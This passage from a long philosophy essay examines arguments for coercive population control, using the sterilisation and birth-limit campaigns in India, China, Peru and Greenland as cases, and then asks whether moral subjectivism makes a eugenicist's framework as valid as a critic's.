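The fourth step is an argument about selection that Hardin borrowed from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist. Darwin expected people with a strong urge to have children to gradually replace those who limited their families. Hardin thought this would happen whether parents passed on the attitude through genes or upbringing. He also asked what a welfare state should do about a religion, race or class that had many children in order to gain power. By this point he was worried about who would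 make up the population as well as its size.

In Hardin's story of the pasture, though, the herdsmen need to limit their cattle, not the number of their children. In a later encyclopedia entry, Hardin describes satellite photographs of a green patch in North Africa, where ranchers had fenced their land and rested each part of it in turn. Outside the fence, nomads' herds had stripped the ground. The fence worked by controlling grazing. A state that worries about carbon emissions can likewise tax carbon, and the tax would also apply to a childless couple with three cars. Hardin could reply that enough people will exhaust any resource, however frugally they live. That is true, but the case for limiting births then depends on how close a country's population is to that size.

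A child also differs from a cow because she may grow up to give other people more than she takes. Her parents pay much of the cost of raising her, and she may later pay for strangers' pensions or invent a better crop. Whether one more birth leaves others worse off overall varies from place to place, but the third step assumes that it always does.

### Is there a right to a large family?

In *On Liberty*, Mill treated having children as conduct that can harm others. He therefore defended laws, then in force in parts of continental Europe, that forbade couples to marry unless they had the means to support a family.

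Mill's claim that such couples wrong the child faces the non-identity problem. He also argued that in a country that is overpopulated, or in danger of becoming so, couples who have more than a very few children injure everyone who lives by wages, because more workers compete for the same jobs. This argument avoids the non-identity problem, since the injured workers already exist, but its economic premise is less secure. Wages rose in England after the Black Death killed much of the workforce, which supports his argument, but extra people also buy things and so create work. In 1869 Mill gave up the theory that employers have a fixed fund to spend on wages.

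A means test also restricts only the poor, so it is closer to selection than a universal limit is. Mill accepted that such laws might be unwise in some places even if they were legitimate, and the evidence from Bavaria suggests he was right to be cautious. Many couples there had children without marrying. About a fifth of births were outside marriage in the 1860s, and the share fell sharply after the state relaxed its marriage rules in 1868.

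In *One Child* (2016), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends limiting every couple to one child. She grants that people may have a right to raise a family, because it is central to many lives, but argues that one child is enough to satisfy that interest. In her view, a right to something does not entitle people to as much of it as they want, and nobody has a right to do what seriously harms others. If large families together cause serious harm, then couples have no right to a second child. She would begin with education, free contraception and incentives, and use fines if those failed. She rejects forced abortion and sterilisation.

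Critics object that one extra child makes no noticeable difference to a planet of eight billion people. Conly can answer that the same is true of one polluter, and governments still fine polluters. It is harder to justify setting the limit at one child. If every couple had exactly one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the third generation would be an eighth of the size of the one that adopted the rule. If the population only needs to stop growing, couples could have two. Conly's principle might still be right, but the specific limit has to be based on demography.

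Fines also burden the poor more than the rich. In 2014, Chinese officials fined the film director Zhang Yimou about 7.5 million yuan for having three children with his wife. He could afford it, while a farmer might have lost his house over a much smaller fine. Scaling fines to income would reduce this inequality.

### Four campaigns

| Place | Period | Main methods | People affected | Main targets |
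|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1975–77 | Quotas, loss of pay or benefits, police raids | About 11 million sterilised, not all by force | Poor men |
| China | 1980–2015 | Birth permits, fines, contraceptive devices, sterilisation, abortion | About 21 million sterilised in 1983 alone | Most couples, with exceptions for many rural and minority families |
| Peru | 1996–2000 | Staff quotas, pressure, deception, threats to food aid | 314,605 women and 24,563 men sterilised, often without valid consent | Poor, rural and Indigenous women |
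| Greenland | 1960s–1991 | Contraceptive devices and injections | At least 4,070 women and girls given devices by the end of 1970, many without consent | Inuit women and girls |

In June 1975 Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency in India, suspended civil liberties and later postponed elections. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his main causes. State governments gave officials and teachers sterilisation quotas, and some who missed them lost pay. In Delhi, many families whose slums the authorities had demolished needed a sterilisation certificate to get a new plot of land. Police rounded up men in some villages, including Muslim ones. Surgeons performed about 8.3 million sterilisations in the year to March 1977, roughly three times the previous year's total, and about three-quarters were vasectomies. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission,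 later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. Voters removed the government in March 1977, and sterilisations fell below a million the following year.

China's leaders applied their one-child limit nationally from 1980. Local officials issued permits for births and fined couples who had children without one. They commonly had women fitted with an intrauterine device (IUD) after a first child, and pressed one parent to be sterilised after a second. In 1983, the harshest year, official statistics recorded about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. From 1984 many provinces let rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl, which gave legal backing to the view that daughters were worth less than sons. Many parents used ultrasound and abortion to ensure they had a son, and by the mid-2000s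 about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls.

The government raised the limit to two children in 2016 and three in 2021. In Xinjiang, Uyghurs had long had looser limits than the Han majority, but in 2022 the United Nations human rights office found credible indications that the authorities there had enforced birth limits coercively since 2017. A policy that was supposed to limit population growth had become much stricter for one ethnic group while the state was urging other citizens to have more children.

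### Peru

Peru's programme officially aimed to widen access to contraception. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2026), found that it was a state policy of mass sterilisation, organised from the highest levels of government. It was directed mainly at rural and Indigenous women with little schooling, on the premise that the state should use socio-economic criteria to limit their choice to conceive. The policy therefore selected people by class, whether or not officials had genetics in mind.

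In its full judgment, the Court quotes a notice telling health workers in Huancavelica, a poor Andean region, to recruit two or three patients a month for sterilisation, depending on their contract. A memo from Piura, in the north, threatened to dismiss a worker who did not find two in October 1997. The health ministry said its targets were estimates of demand and that it set no quotas for individual staff, but both documents seem to contradict this. Community leaders reported that nurses cut the food aid of women who refused sterilisation and insulted them for wanting to have children "like guinea pigs".

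Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three, went to a health post in June 1997 for dental treatment. Nurses then visited her home repeatedly until she signed a form agreeing to have her tubes tied. She had a severe allergic reaction during the operation, in a building not equipped for emergencies, and died nineteen days later. The Court held that her signature was not consent, because staff had pressured her and had not properly explained the risks or the alternatives. It ordered Peru to pursue the investigation and, where appropriate, punish those responsible. The Court reached its judgment in November 2025 and made it public on 5 March 2026 (Carranza Ko, 2026, *The Celia Ramos Ruling and the Long Fight for Justice in Peru*).

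On 22 October 2026, Peruvian prosecutors closed the main criminal investigation, which had identified 4,172 victims and 52 suspects. They accepted that the sterilisations were systematic and amounted to a crime against humanity, but decided that the time limit for prosecution had passed (Jara, *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*, 2026). They relied on a 2024 law that applies such limits to crimes against humanity committed before July 2002 (Amnesty International USA, *Peru*, 2026). Prosecutors had shelved an earlier investigation in 2009 and reopened it in 2011 (UN women's rights committee, *Carbajal Cepeda y otras vs. Perú*). More than 4,000 victims are challenging the latest closure (CEJIL, *Más de 4.000 víctimas impugnarán decisión de Fiscalía de archivar investigación*, 2026). By 4 December, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights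 had asked Peru to reverse the decision (Eljuri, *Cidh exige revertir el archivo del caso de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*, 2026).

### Greenland

Greenland's population grew quickly after the Second World War as health care and living conditions improved, and Danish health authorities responded with a birth control campaign. EJIL: Talk!'s *Repairing and Re-pairing* (2026) summarises a historical investigation commissioned by the Danish and Greenlandic governments. By the end of 1970, at least 4,070 women and girls had IUDs, roughly half of those of childbearing age. Some were only twelve. Most of the 354 women who gave testimony said they had not consented.

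The campaign's defenders say that Greenland had one of the highest birth rates in the world, that the authorities wanted to reduce abortions among young women, and that Greenlandic officials did not object (Garde, 2026, *Dinamarca indemnizará a groenlandesas víctimas de la implantación de espirales anticonceptivas*). These are good reasons to offer contraception, but none is a reason for doctors to skip asking for consent first.

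In August 2026 the Danish parliament voted 100 to 10 to pay each victim 300,000 kroner, about 40,000 euros. A separate lawsuit by 143 women should reach court in 2027. The day after the vote, Greenland's government published two expert reports on whether the campaign had violated human rights and whether it was genocide. Cyprus Mail's *Forced birth control in Greenland violated women's rights but didn't constitute genocide* (2026) correctly reports that both found a breach of the right to private life, but only one ruled out genocide. That report found no evidence of intent to destroy the Greenlandic population. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Indigenous women, girls was genocide* (2026), Greenland's government rejected it as falling short of scientific standards. The report the government accepted left the question of genocide open and called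 for a study of other Danish policies towards Greenlandic families.

The disagreement is about intent. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, measures to prevent births within a group count as genocide only if they are intended to destroy the group in whole or in part. According to the accepted report, it is hard to see how trying to substantially reduce one ethnic group's population could fail to meet that test. A defender of Denmark could answer that slowing a population's growth is different from shrinking it. The women's complaint does not depend on intent, because fitting a device in a girl without her consent would have been wrong even if the campaign had also covered Copenhagen.

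### China and Kerala

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier essays that compulsion was unnecessary. He compared China with Kerala, a state in southern India that had no compulsory limit but had good schools and health care. The figures are the average number of children per woman:

| | 1979 | 1991 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Kerala | 3.0 | 1.8 | 40% |
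| Tamil Nadu | 3.5 | 2.2 | 37% |

Kerala's fertility rate started slightly above China's and ended below it. Sen attributed this largely to women's education and employment, noting that 86 per cent of Kerala's women could read, compared with 68 per cent of China's. Women with schooling and some independence tend to want fewer children, and parents have less reason to have extra children when most survive. Kerala also avoided the rise in deaths among baby girls that worried Sen in China.

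Kerala is a favourable case for Sen, since it had invested in schools for generations and had about 29 million people, compared with more than a billion in China. A poorer region could not have copied it in ten years. But Tamil Nadu had lower female literacy than Kerala, and its fertility still fell faster than China's, with an energetic family planning programme and no legal limit on births. The comparison does not prove that persuasion would have worked everywhere, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that only force could have lowered fertility as quickly.

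The Chinese government has claimed that its policy prevented 400 million births. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai rejected this figure in 2015. They pointed out that fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three by 1979, and that it also fell sharply in other countries as they developed. The demographer Daniel Goodkind replied in 2017 that critics had never produced an estimate of their own. Based on the experience of other countries, he calculated that China would have had 360 to 520 million more people by 2015 without birth restrictions.

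They are partly measuring different things. Goodkind counts all restrictions since the early 1970s, when a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children put couples under heavy pressure. The early fall in births is therefore weak evidence for the one-child limit, but it is not clear evidence for voluntary choice either. Even if Goodkind is right about the size of the effect, it shows only that compulsion reduced births. To justify compulsion, its defenders would also have to show that a slower, voluntary decline would have been disastrous, and Kerala and Tamil Nadu make that hard to believe.

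### When births fall too far

When Hardin wrote, women worldwide averaged about five children. By 2024 the figure was about 2.2, and more than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population stable. The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. China recorded about 9.5 million births in 2024, roughly half as many as in 2016.

Hardin held that morality is "system-sensitive", meaning that whether an act is acceptable depends on the state of the world at the time. By that standard, his case has weakened. His fourth step has also held up poorly so far, since most of the fall in birth rates came from couples who chose smaller families, and their choice has not yet left the world full of people who won't limit theirs. Some countries, such as Niger, are still growing very fast, and eight billion people may be too many for the climate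 even if numbers soon stop rising. But nearly all the adults of 2045 are already alive, so a one-child rule adopted today would do little to cut emissions before then.

Governments that want more births can also coerce people. In 1966 Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, banned most abortions, and his government also restricted contraception and later taxed the childless. Births nearly doubled in a year, then fell back as women found illegal ways to end their pregnancies. By 1989, close to 10,000 women had died from unsafe abortions. A state that wants more children must show that coercion is necessary and morally permissible, just as a state that wants fewer must. Either kind of state can also select who has children, as Nazi Germany did when it punished abortion among women it considered healthy while sterilising others.

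### The theories' verdicts

A total utilitarian's answer depends on whether an extra person takes more well-being from others than they have themselves. Suppose 1,000 people live in a valley with a well-being of 80 each. If 200 more births would bring everyone down to 70, total well-being would still rise from 80,000 to 84,000, and a limit would make things worse. If the births would bring everyone down to 60, the total would fall to 72,000, and a limit might be justified if enforcing it did little harm. The best case for a limit rests on long-term effects. If overcrowding ruined the soil, the valley might support only a few hundred people for centuries afterwards, so fewer births now could mean more good lives in the long run. Without evidence of such lasting damage, the total view supports larger populations, and its defenders have more trouble rejecting Ceaușescu's coercion to raise the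 birth rate than Hardin's case for coercive limits.

An average utilitarian would favour a limit in both versions of the valley, since average well-being falls either way. This theory supports population control more readily than the others, but it can also support selecting who has children. If poor families' children can expect below-average lives, the average rises when only the poor have fewer children, which is roughly what Peru's officials tried to achieve. An average utilitarian can answer that forced surgery makes poor people worse off, and that schools and wages would raise the average with less suffering. The case for limits depends mostly on whether population growth really lowers other people's well-being. If a larger population turned out to be more inventive and richer per person, an average utilitarian would oppose limits and might favour pressure to have children.

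Rights theorists care more about how a state limits births than about how large its population is. Hardin compares having a child to taking from a shared pasture, but rights theorists hold that a woman's body is not a shared resource. They therefore reject what was done to Celia Ramos and to the girls in Greenland, however crowded either place was. This reasoning does not clearly rule out Conly's fines, since a couple who pay more tax after a second child keep control of their bodies and already have a family. Some rights theorists would reject the fines as well, because they think the couple should decide how many children to have. Their answer could change if the danger were so immediate that each further birth would cause someone else's death, as on a ship with a fixed supply of air. Population growth takes decades, which leaves time to lower birth rates through schools and clinics.

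Contract theorists should find Hardin's formula of mutual coercion attractive, because it is close to what they mean by fair terms. People who did not know their own place in society could agree to an equal limit on births if each gained more from other people's restraint than they lost by their own. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed giving everyone an equal allowance of tradable certificates for having children. People who knew they might turn out to be poor would worry about having to sell theirs.

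A majority vote is weaker protection than agreement behind a veil of ignorance, because a majority can vote for limits that fall mainly on others. None of the four campaigns had even the majority agreement that Hardin required. India's government acted while elections were suspended, and voters removed it at the next election. Chinese citizens had no free vote, Peruvian officials presented their programme as voluntary, and the women in Greenland often did not know what doctors had done to them. Contract theorists would accept a mild, equal limit if voluntary restraint were clearly failing and everyone stood to lose from it, but Sen's figures suggest that these conditions are rarely met.

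Virtue theorists can defend choosing a small family more easily than forcing people to have one. A considerate person does not take more than her share of something scarce, and if a second or third child really did leave the neighbours short of water, she would think about that before conceiving. Hardin thought relying on such people was useless. But a nurse who has to find two patients by the end of the month learns to see a mother of three as a number towards her quota. Peruvian women reported the kind of insults one would expect from that. A modest tax, adopted after open debate, would not require officials to lie to people or look down on them. If the shortage were real and the tax fell on rich and poor in proportion to their means, a virtue theorist could support it as she supports other laws that require citizens to share a burden.

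## If morality is subjective, are all ethical frameworks equally valid?

Critics of forced sterilisation, whichever theory they hold, rely at some point on a moral claim that a determined eugenicist can reject. Utilitarians hold that everyone's well-being counts equally, which Pearson would have denied. Defenders of rights hold that Carrie Buck's body was her own, whereas Aristotle thought that citizens belonged to the state. No experiment could settle either dispute. Some people conclude that morality is subjective, and that the eugenicist's framework is therefore as good as anyone else's. Their reasoning has four steps:

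1. No moral judgement is true independently of people's attitudes.
2. So nothing outside those attitudes makes the critic's framework better than the eugenicist's.
3. So the two frameworks are equally valid.
4. So the critic has no business condemning the eugenicist, still less stopping him.

Many philosophers accept that moral truth depends on attitudes. If they are right, nothing outside attitudes favours critics of coercive eugenics over its supporters, but it does not follow that their frameworks are equally valid. Calling two frameworks equal is a way of ranking them, and it requires a standard as much as calling one better does. Without a standard independent of attitudes, the supporter's framework is neither worse than the critic's nor equal to it.

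### Four accounts of one sentence

Philosophers who deny that there are objective moral truths disagree about what "Forced sterilisation is wrong" means.

On simple subjectivism, "Forced sterilisation is wrong" means "I disapprove of forced sterilisation". A critic who says this and a eugenicist who denies it are then both speaking truly, provided they are sincere. The philosopher Charles Stevenson objected that the two would not be disagreeing, any more than two people disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978) discusses this objection and a more careful version of subjectivism that Richard Brandt once suggested. On Brandt's version, calling an act wrong means that the speaker would feel bound to avoid it if she were impartial, fully informed and in a normal state of mind. Speakers can then be mistaken about what is wrong,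 since few of them are impartial or fully informed.

Cultural relativists hold that moral truth depends on a society's code rather than one person's attitudes. Forced sterilisation might then be wrong in Sweden today but not in 1941. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), relativists have to decide whether a society's code is what its members think it requires or what its fundamental standards imply. The difference matters for the United States in 1927, when the Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation and dismissed the argument that it violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

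The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie defended error theory in 1977. He thought that people who make moral claims are trying to describe objective values, and that these claims are false because there are no such values, just as "She is a witch" is false of every woman because there are no witches. Prospect's *Ethics is invented not encountered* describes one of his arguments, that objective values would be very strange and people would need an equally strange faculty to perceive them. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, presents the theory as a claim about affirmative judgements, such as "giving to the poor is morally obligatory". That restriction avoids a puzzle, because if "Sterilisation is wrong" is false, then "Sterilisation is not wrong" seems to be true, even though it is also a moral claim.

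Expressivists think that someone who says "forced sterilisation is wrong" is expressing disapproval, not describing anything, even their own mind. They express disapproval much as a person groaning expresses pain without reporting it. This explains how the critic and the eugenicist can disagree without either having a false belief. Their attitudes conflict, as a couple's do when one wants to move to the coast and the other refuses.

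### Three meanings of "equally valid"

Calling two moral frameworks equally valid may mean that they are equally true, equally justified or equally deserving of respect. The table compares "Forced sterilisation is wrong" with the eugenicist's claim that it is right.

| View | Equally true? | Equally justified? | Equally deserving of respect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | Each is true for the person who makes it | Each by its speaker's own standards, if both have their facts right | Only for people whose own attitudes favour it |
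| Cultural relativism | No. In one society, at most one is true | No. One fits a given society's code better | Only where the society's code requires it |
| Error theory | Both are false | Neither is justified | No. "Deserving" is a moral claim too |
| Expressivism | No. Calling both true means endorsing both | Only for someone who accepts both sets of reasons | Only for someone who favours respecting both |

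Subjectivism comes closest to implying that all ethical frameworks are equally valid. Brandt even defined relativism as the thesis that some conflicting ethical opinions are "equally valid". But a critic of eugenics who asks whether the state should sterilise a woman is making up her own mind, and by her own standard the eugenicist's answer is wrong. To treat his view as equal, she would have to give his standard as much weight as hers, and subjectivism doesn't require this. Harman notes that anyone who tries to agree with both sides of a real conflict ends up disagreeing with himself.

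Cultural relativism implies almost the opposite of equal validity, because within any one society either the critic or the eugenicist is mistaken, and it could easily be the critic. Japan's parliament passed its sterilisation law unanimously, so if majority opinion sets the moral code, a patient who called the law wrong in 1948 was making a moral error. *Styles of Moral Relativism*, a chapter on the history of these ideas, raises the worry that this kind of relativism sides with the strong, although the victims it has in mind belong to the culture too. A relativist can reply that the code is whatever reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. But an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that it is then unclear why only members should count, and not all reasonable people.

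Error theory does make the claims for and against coercive eugenics equal, since it holds that both are false. This doesn't help the eugenicist, because his case depends on the claim that the world would be better with fewer people of a certain kind, and that moral claim would be false too. Forced sterilisation would be permitted only in the sense that no true moral rule forbids it, and the same would be true of hiding the patients, voting the government out or jailing the surgeon. The eugenicist therefore couldn't use that permission as an argument against his opponents.

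Most modern expressivists say that calling a moral claim true is just a way of endorsing it. Someone who said it was true that forced sterilisation is wrong, and also true that it is right, would therefore be both opposing and supporting it.

Justification depends partly on facts, and on all four views, whether feeblemindedness was a single recessive condition did not depend on anyone's attitudes. Harman says that, for a relativist of Brandt's kind, two conflicting judgements are both correct only if neither rests on factual mistakes or bad reasoning. Virginia's officials would have failed that test. A eugenicist who got all the facts right might pass it. A subjectivist would then have to admit that the eugenicist's view was justified by the eugenicist's own standards, though a critic would still have no reason to adopt them.

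A critic can respect a sincere eugenicist as a person, listening carefully to him and defending his right to publish, without respecting his view or thinking that his policy should be tried. Some prominent relativists deny that every moral code is acceptable. The philosopher David Wong holds that there is more than one true morality, but that any true morality has to promote both cooperation and the flourishing of individuals. A code that treated individuals as expendable for the good of the race would have trouble meeting that condition, though a code that allowed compulsory embryo tests for Tay-Sachs might meet it.

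### Williams on the duty of tolerance

The fourth step, from equal validity to leaving others alone, has often appealed to decent people. In 1947, only two years after the Nazi regime fell, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), the statement's drafters hoped that outsiders could restrain a government bent on conquest by appealing to its people's own underlying values. The notes ask why, if outsiders may use their own values in deciding to make that appeal, they may not also use them in deciding to act more directly.

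In his 1972 chapter *Interlude*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams called the popular form of relativism "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". He took it to claim that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", that "right for a society" means something like "useful to its functioning", and that it is therefore wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

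The relativist's conclusion that interfering with other societies is wrong without qualification contradicts her opening claim that "wrong" can only mean "wrong for a given society". Under that definition, she can say only that interfering would be bad for the functioning of her own society. Williams points out that this is not what she meant and that it may well be false. Britain and its allies, for example, had strong reasons of their own to interfere with Nazi Germany.

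Williams also attacked the idea of what is useful to "a society", because the term can mean two things. If a society is a group defined by its values, it must by definition keep those values to survive. If it is a set of people and their descendants, it can survive a great change of values. Under the first definition, the German sterilisation law of 1933 was "right for Germany" only because Germany is defined as a country that believed in racial hygiene. Under the second, the law looks perverse, since the 400,000 people it sterilised were mostly Germans, who could no longer have descendants.

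Williams gives the example of the Spanish soldiers who entered Mexico with Cortés and were horrified by the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed people. To the objection that the Spanish had no right to be there, Williams replies that this is itself a nonrelative moral judgement, and that a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody isn't obliged to stay out of it because he is trespassing. In the same way, an American in 1934 whose own state sterilised people was badly placed to lecture the Germans, but that did not make the German sterilisations acceptable. Williams does not think interference is usually wise, and he acknowledges that many people have interfered in other societies without understanding them, often more brutally than the people they were trying to stop.

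According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong has tried to defend the link between relativism and tolerance by adding a moral principle. It forbids interfering with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If another society's values differ deeply from ours, we may be unable to justify interfering in terms its members could accept. Critics have noted that the principle does not follow from relativism. It also gives eugenicists little protection from outside interference. An official who orders an operation on a woman who refuses it is interfering with her drastically, so he must justify the operation to her before he can use the principle to object to foreign interference.

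Surveys cited in the encyclopedia suggest that relativists are somewhat more tolerant than other people, and Prospect suggests that a little doubt about the objectivity of values could help opponents stop fighting. That may be a good reason to encourage such doubt, which would have been useful to Holmes, who wrote about the Buck family with great confidence. But its benefits may be limited, since Galton's relativism did not stop him from ranking citizens by their usefulness.

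### Mackie and Dworkin on standing outside morality

Mackie distinguished first-order moral questions, such as whether to sterilise someone, from second-order questions about what moral judgements are and whether any are objectively true. LibreTexts' *JL Mackie* reprints an extract in which he calls views on the two "completely independent". A person can hold strong, ordinary moral convictions while believing that those convictions are only attitudes.

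The history of eugenics supports the view that second-order beliefs, which concern the status of morality itself, don't settle what to do. Holmes was sceptical about absolute moral truths and enthusiastically upheld Virginia's sterilization law. Mackie was at least as sceptical, but later defended a moral theory based on individual rights. They could have agreed on every second-order question and still voted on opposite sides in *Buck v. Bell*. If so, subjectivism cannot oblige anyone to treat eugenics as an open option.

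The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought Mackie's separation was an illusion. In a talk recorded in the Carnegie Council's *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he imagined an argument about abortion. One person thinks it is always wrong, another thinks it is sometimes a duty, and a third thinks it raises no moral issue at all. A fourth says all three are mistaken because there are no values "out there in the universe", a position Dworkin called "unearned skepticism".

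In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), Ronald Dworkin argues that a sceptic who claims to be looking at morality from outside is still taking a moral position. Suppose she says that no view about sterilising Carrie Buck is better than any other. She is then denying that the state had a duty to leave Buck alone, which Virginia's lawyers also denied. On Dworkin's account, she owes moral reasons for that denial, such as a reason to think that Buck's interest in having children did not matter much, and the observation that the universe contains no moral facts is not a moral reason.

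Error theorists reply that Dworkin misunderstands them. They claim that sterilising Buck had no moral status at all, which is different from saying it was acceptable, just as an atheist who denies that an act is a sin is not calling it holy. Tormin's *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism* defends the sceptic's position. A response in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service questions whether Dworkin himself avoids second-order claims, since he calls his belief in moral truth "full-blooded", which sounds like a metaphysical claim.

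These are good objections to the thesis that all metaethics is really ethics, but a narrower version of Dworkin's point still holds. Someone who says "no view is better" to make a critic stop protesting is giving advice about what to do, and needs a reason for that advice. The inference therefore fails on either philosopher's view. If Mackie is right, a claim about the nature of morality has no practical consequences, and if Dworkin is right, a claim with practical consequences needs moral support, which subjectivism alone does not provide.

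### Harman on Hitler

Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, agreed that the relativism Williams attacked was incoherent, but complained that critics had picked an easy target. He offered a better version in a 1975 article, which appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). Harman thought an act can be wrong only in relation to an implicit agreement among people who intend to keep to it as long as others do. He compared this to size. A dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large.

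Harman applied his relativism only to what he called inner judgements, which say that a person ought or ought not to do something, or that it was wrong *of him* to do it. Someone who makes an inner judgement implies that the person has reasons to act differently, and Harman held that such reasons have to come from the person's own goals and intentions. So he thought it odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the murder of the Jews. The remark sounds too weak because Hitler seemed to be beyond the reach of the considerations that would have moved anyone else. The scale of the crime doesn't explain the oddness. Stalin also killed millions, but Harman could imagine him as an admirer might, acting in anguish to prevent something worse, and it would make sense to say that this Stalin ought not to have done it.

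The hardest case for a critic who accepts relativism is a doctor who truly cared about nothing except the race. He would be in Hitler's position, and the critic could not say that he ought to have left his patients alone. Similarly, Harman thought in 1978 that the rule against killing does not apply to professional killers who have no qualms, provided that they are not ignorant, confused or irrational.

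Even so, Harman's theory does not make the Nazi's framework equally valid. It rules out one form of blame, but still allows people to say that Hitler was evil and that what he did was wrong and should never have happened. His relativism also does not cover the judgement that an institution is unjust, so a follower of Harman can condemn the hereditary health courts without examining the judges' motives. Harman declined to say whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

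In *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), Lomasky disputes Harman's claim that it makes no sense to tell someone he ought not to do something if moral objections cannot move him. Harman's example was an employee of a murder company who has a contract to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt and would only laugh at moral objections. Lomasky contrasts this man with a car that hits a pedestrian. Telling a car that it ought not to have done so is senseless because a car cannot respond to any reasons. But the gangster would understand "You ought to kill Ortcutt" and agree with it, and Lomasky argues that if this sentence makes sense, so does its denial.

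Lomasky also describes a friend who hates murder but worries that the gangster should keep his promise. Telling this friend "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" would be useful because it could change the friend's mind. Lomasky concludes that reproaching the gangster is usually pointless but not meaningless. His explanation seems better than Harman's, since people often condemn dead tyrants with no hope of influencing them, and listeners understand what they mean.

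Harman also assumes that reasons depend on what a person already wants. Kantians deny this, and he acknowledged setting their view aside without a full argument. If Kantians are right, even the most dedicated racial hygienist had a reason to stop, whether or not he felt it.

Few eugenicists were as far beyond the reach of moral reasons as Hitler is in Harman's account. Swedish legislators believed in consent, and their 1941 law required it from everyone they thought able to give it. A well-meaning doctor who sterilises a frightened woman out of pity resembles Stalin as an admirer sees him, and Harman's theory allows a critic to tell the doctor that he ought not to have done it.

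### Is wrongness relative to the critic enough?

Moral realists believe that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone's attitudes are, and they think this defence of the critic concedes too much. If subjectivism is correct, sterilising Carrie Buck was wrong relative to the critic's attitudes and right relative to Priddy's, and nothing about the operation itself makes either of them mistaken. Realists want to say that Priddy was wrong about what he was morally permitted to do to her, just as he was wrong about her intelligence. Their objection is strongest in an imagined world where eugenicists have persuaded everyone, including their patients, because no one there has an attitude that would make forced sterilisation wrong.

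A subjectivist can answer that she judges a world where everyone approves of coercive eugenic operations by the attitudes she has now, and that she finds it appalling. She doesn't think universal approval would excuse the operations. The realist will say that this is still only her attitude, and she will have to agree.

R. M. Hare imagined two worlds, one with objective values built into it and another in which those values had been annihilated, while people in both went on caring about the same things. He could see no difference between them. Mackie replied, in a passage that appears online as *Extract 8*, that something backs up some or all of people's concerns in the first world, while nothing does in the second. He believed that the real world is of the second kind, but he agreed with the realists about what it lacks. Objective values would not have made Buck any safer from Virginia's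 surgeons, but they could have made her protest correct regardless of who heard it.

Rejecting equal validity does not answer this complaint. A subjectivist can condemn forced sterilisation without contradicting herself, but that does not show that subjectivism is false or that utilitarianism, Kant's theory or any other framework is objectively correct.

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question, about 11 per cent favoured expressivism and 5 per cent error theory. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show them almost evenly split over whether the meaning of life is subjective (33 per cent) or objective (32 per cent), so they do not call everything objective out of habit. A majority of experts is some evidence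 for realism, but philosophers have long argued about it without settling it.

Even if the majority is right that objective moral truths exist, people still have to find out what they are. Pope Pius XI and Hastings Rashdall both believed in such truths, but Pius held that the state must not sterilize innocent people, while Rashdall was willing to sacrifice whole peoples.

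## What can a subjectivist say against a consistent eugenicist?

Whether or not there are objective moral truths, a critic who wants to change a eugenicist's mind has to begin with something he already accepts. She can show that he has his facts wrong, or that he exempts his own family from his principle. She can also ask him to imagine being the patient, or argue that he would feel differently if he knew more. A subjectivist can make all of these criticisms, because none of them depends on there being moral facts.

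Subjectivists can still show that a consistent eugenicist is mistaken by his own standards. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) defends a view of this kind, taken from the philosopher Sharon Street. On her view, a judgement about what someone has reason to do is correct if it fits the facts and the rest of that person's values. Hopster's example is Laura, who orders bluefin tuna in a restaurant. She may not know that the species is endangered. She may know this and disapprove of eating endangered species, but not think of it when she orders. Or she may never have wondered whether eating tuna was wrong, because her parents regularly ordered it. If she cares about knowing the facts and using her imagination, she could be mistaken in any of these ways without feeling any doubt.

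### False beliefs

Allen Buchanan argues in *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007) that many eugenicists believed in individual rights but misapplied them. Some thought the country faced a catastrophe in which rights had to give way, some thought society was defending itself against an attack, and others denied that the people they sterilised had the same rights as everyone else. They held these views because of false beliefs, many of which they had taken on trust from supposed experts. Buchanan therefore thinks that much of what happened is missed by the lesson philosophers often draw, that eugenicists went wrong by putting the general good above individual rights, which he sums up as "More Kant, less Bentham!" He wants ethicists to study how institutions spread false beliefs, as well as which principles are right.

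Holmes justified overriding Carrie Buck's rights by claiming that incompetence was swamping the country. A critic who shows that there was no such emergency removes that justification without having to defend a moral claim of their own.

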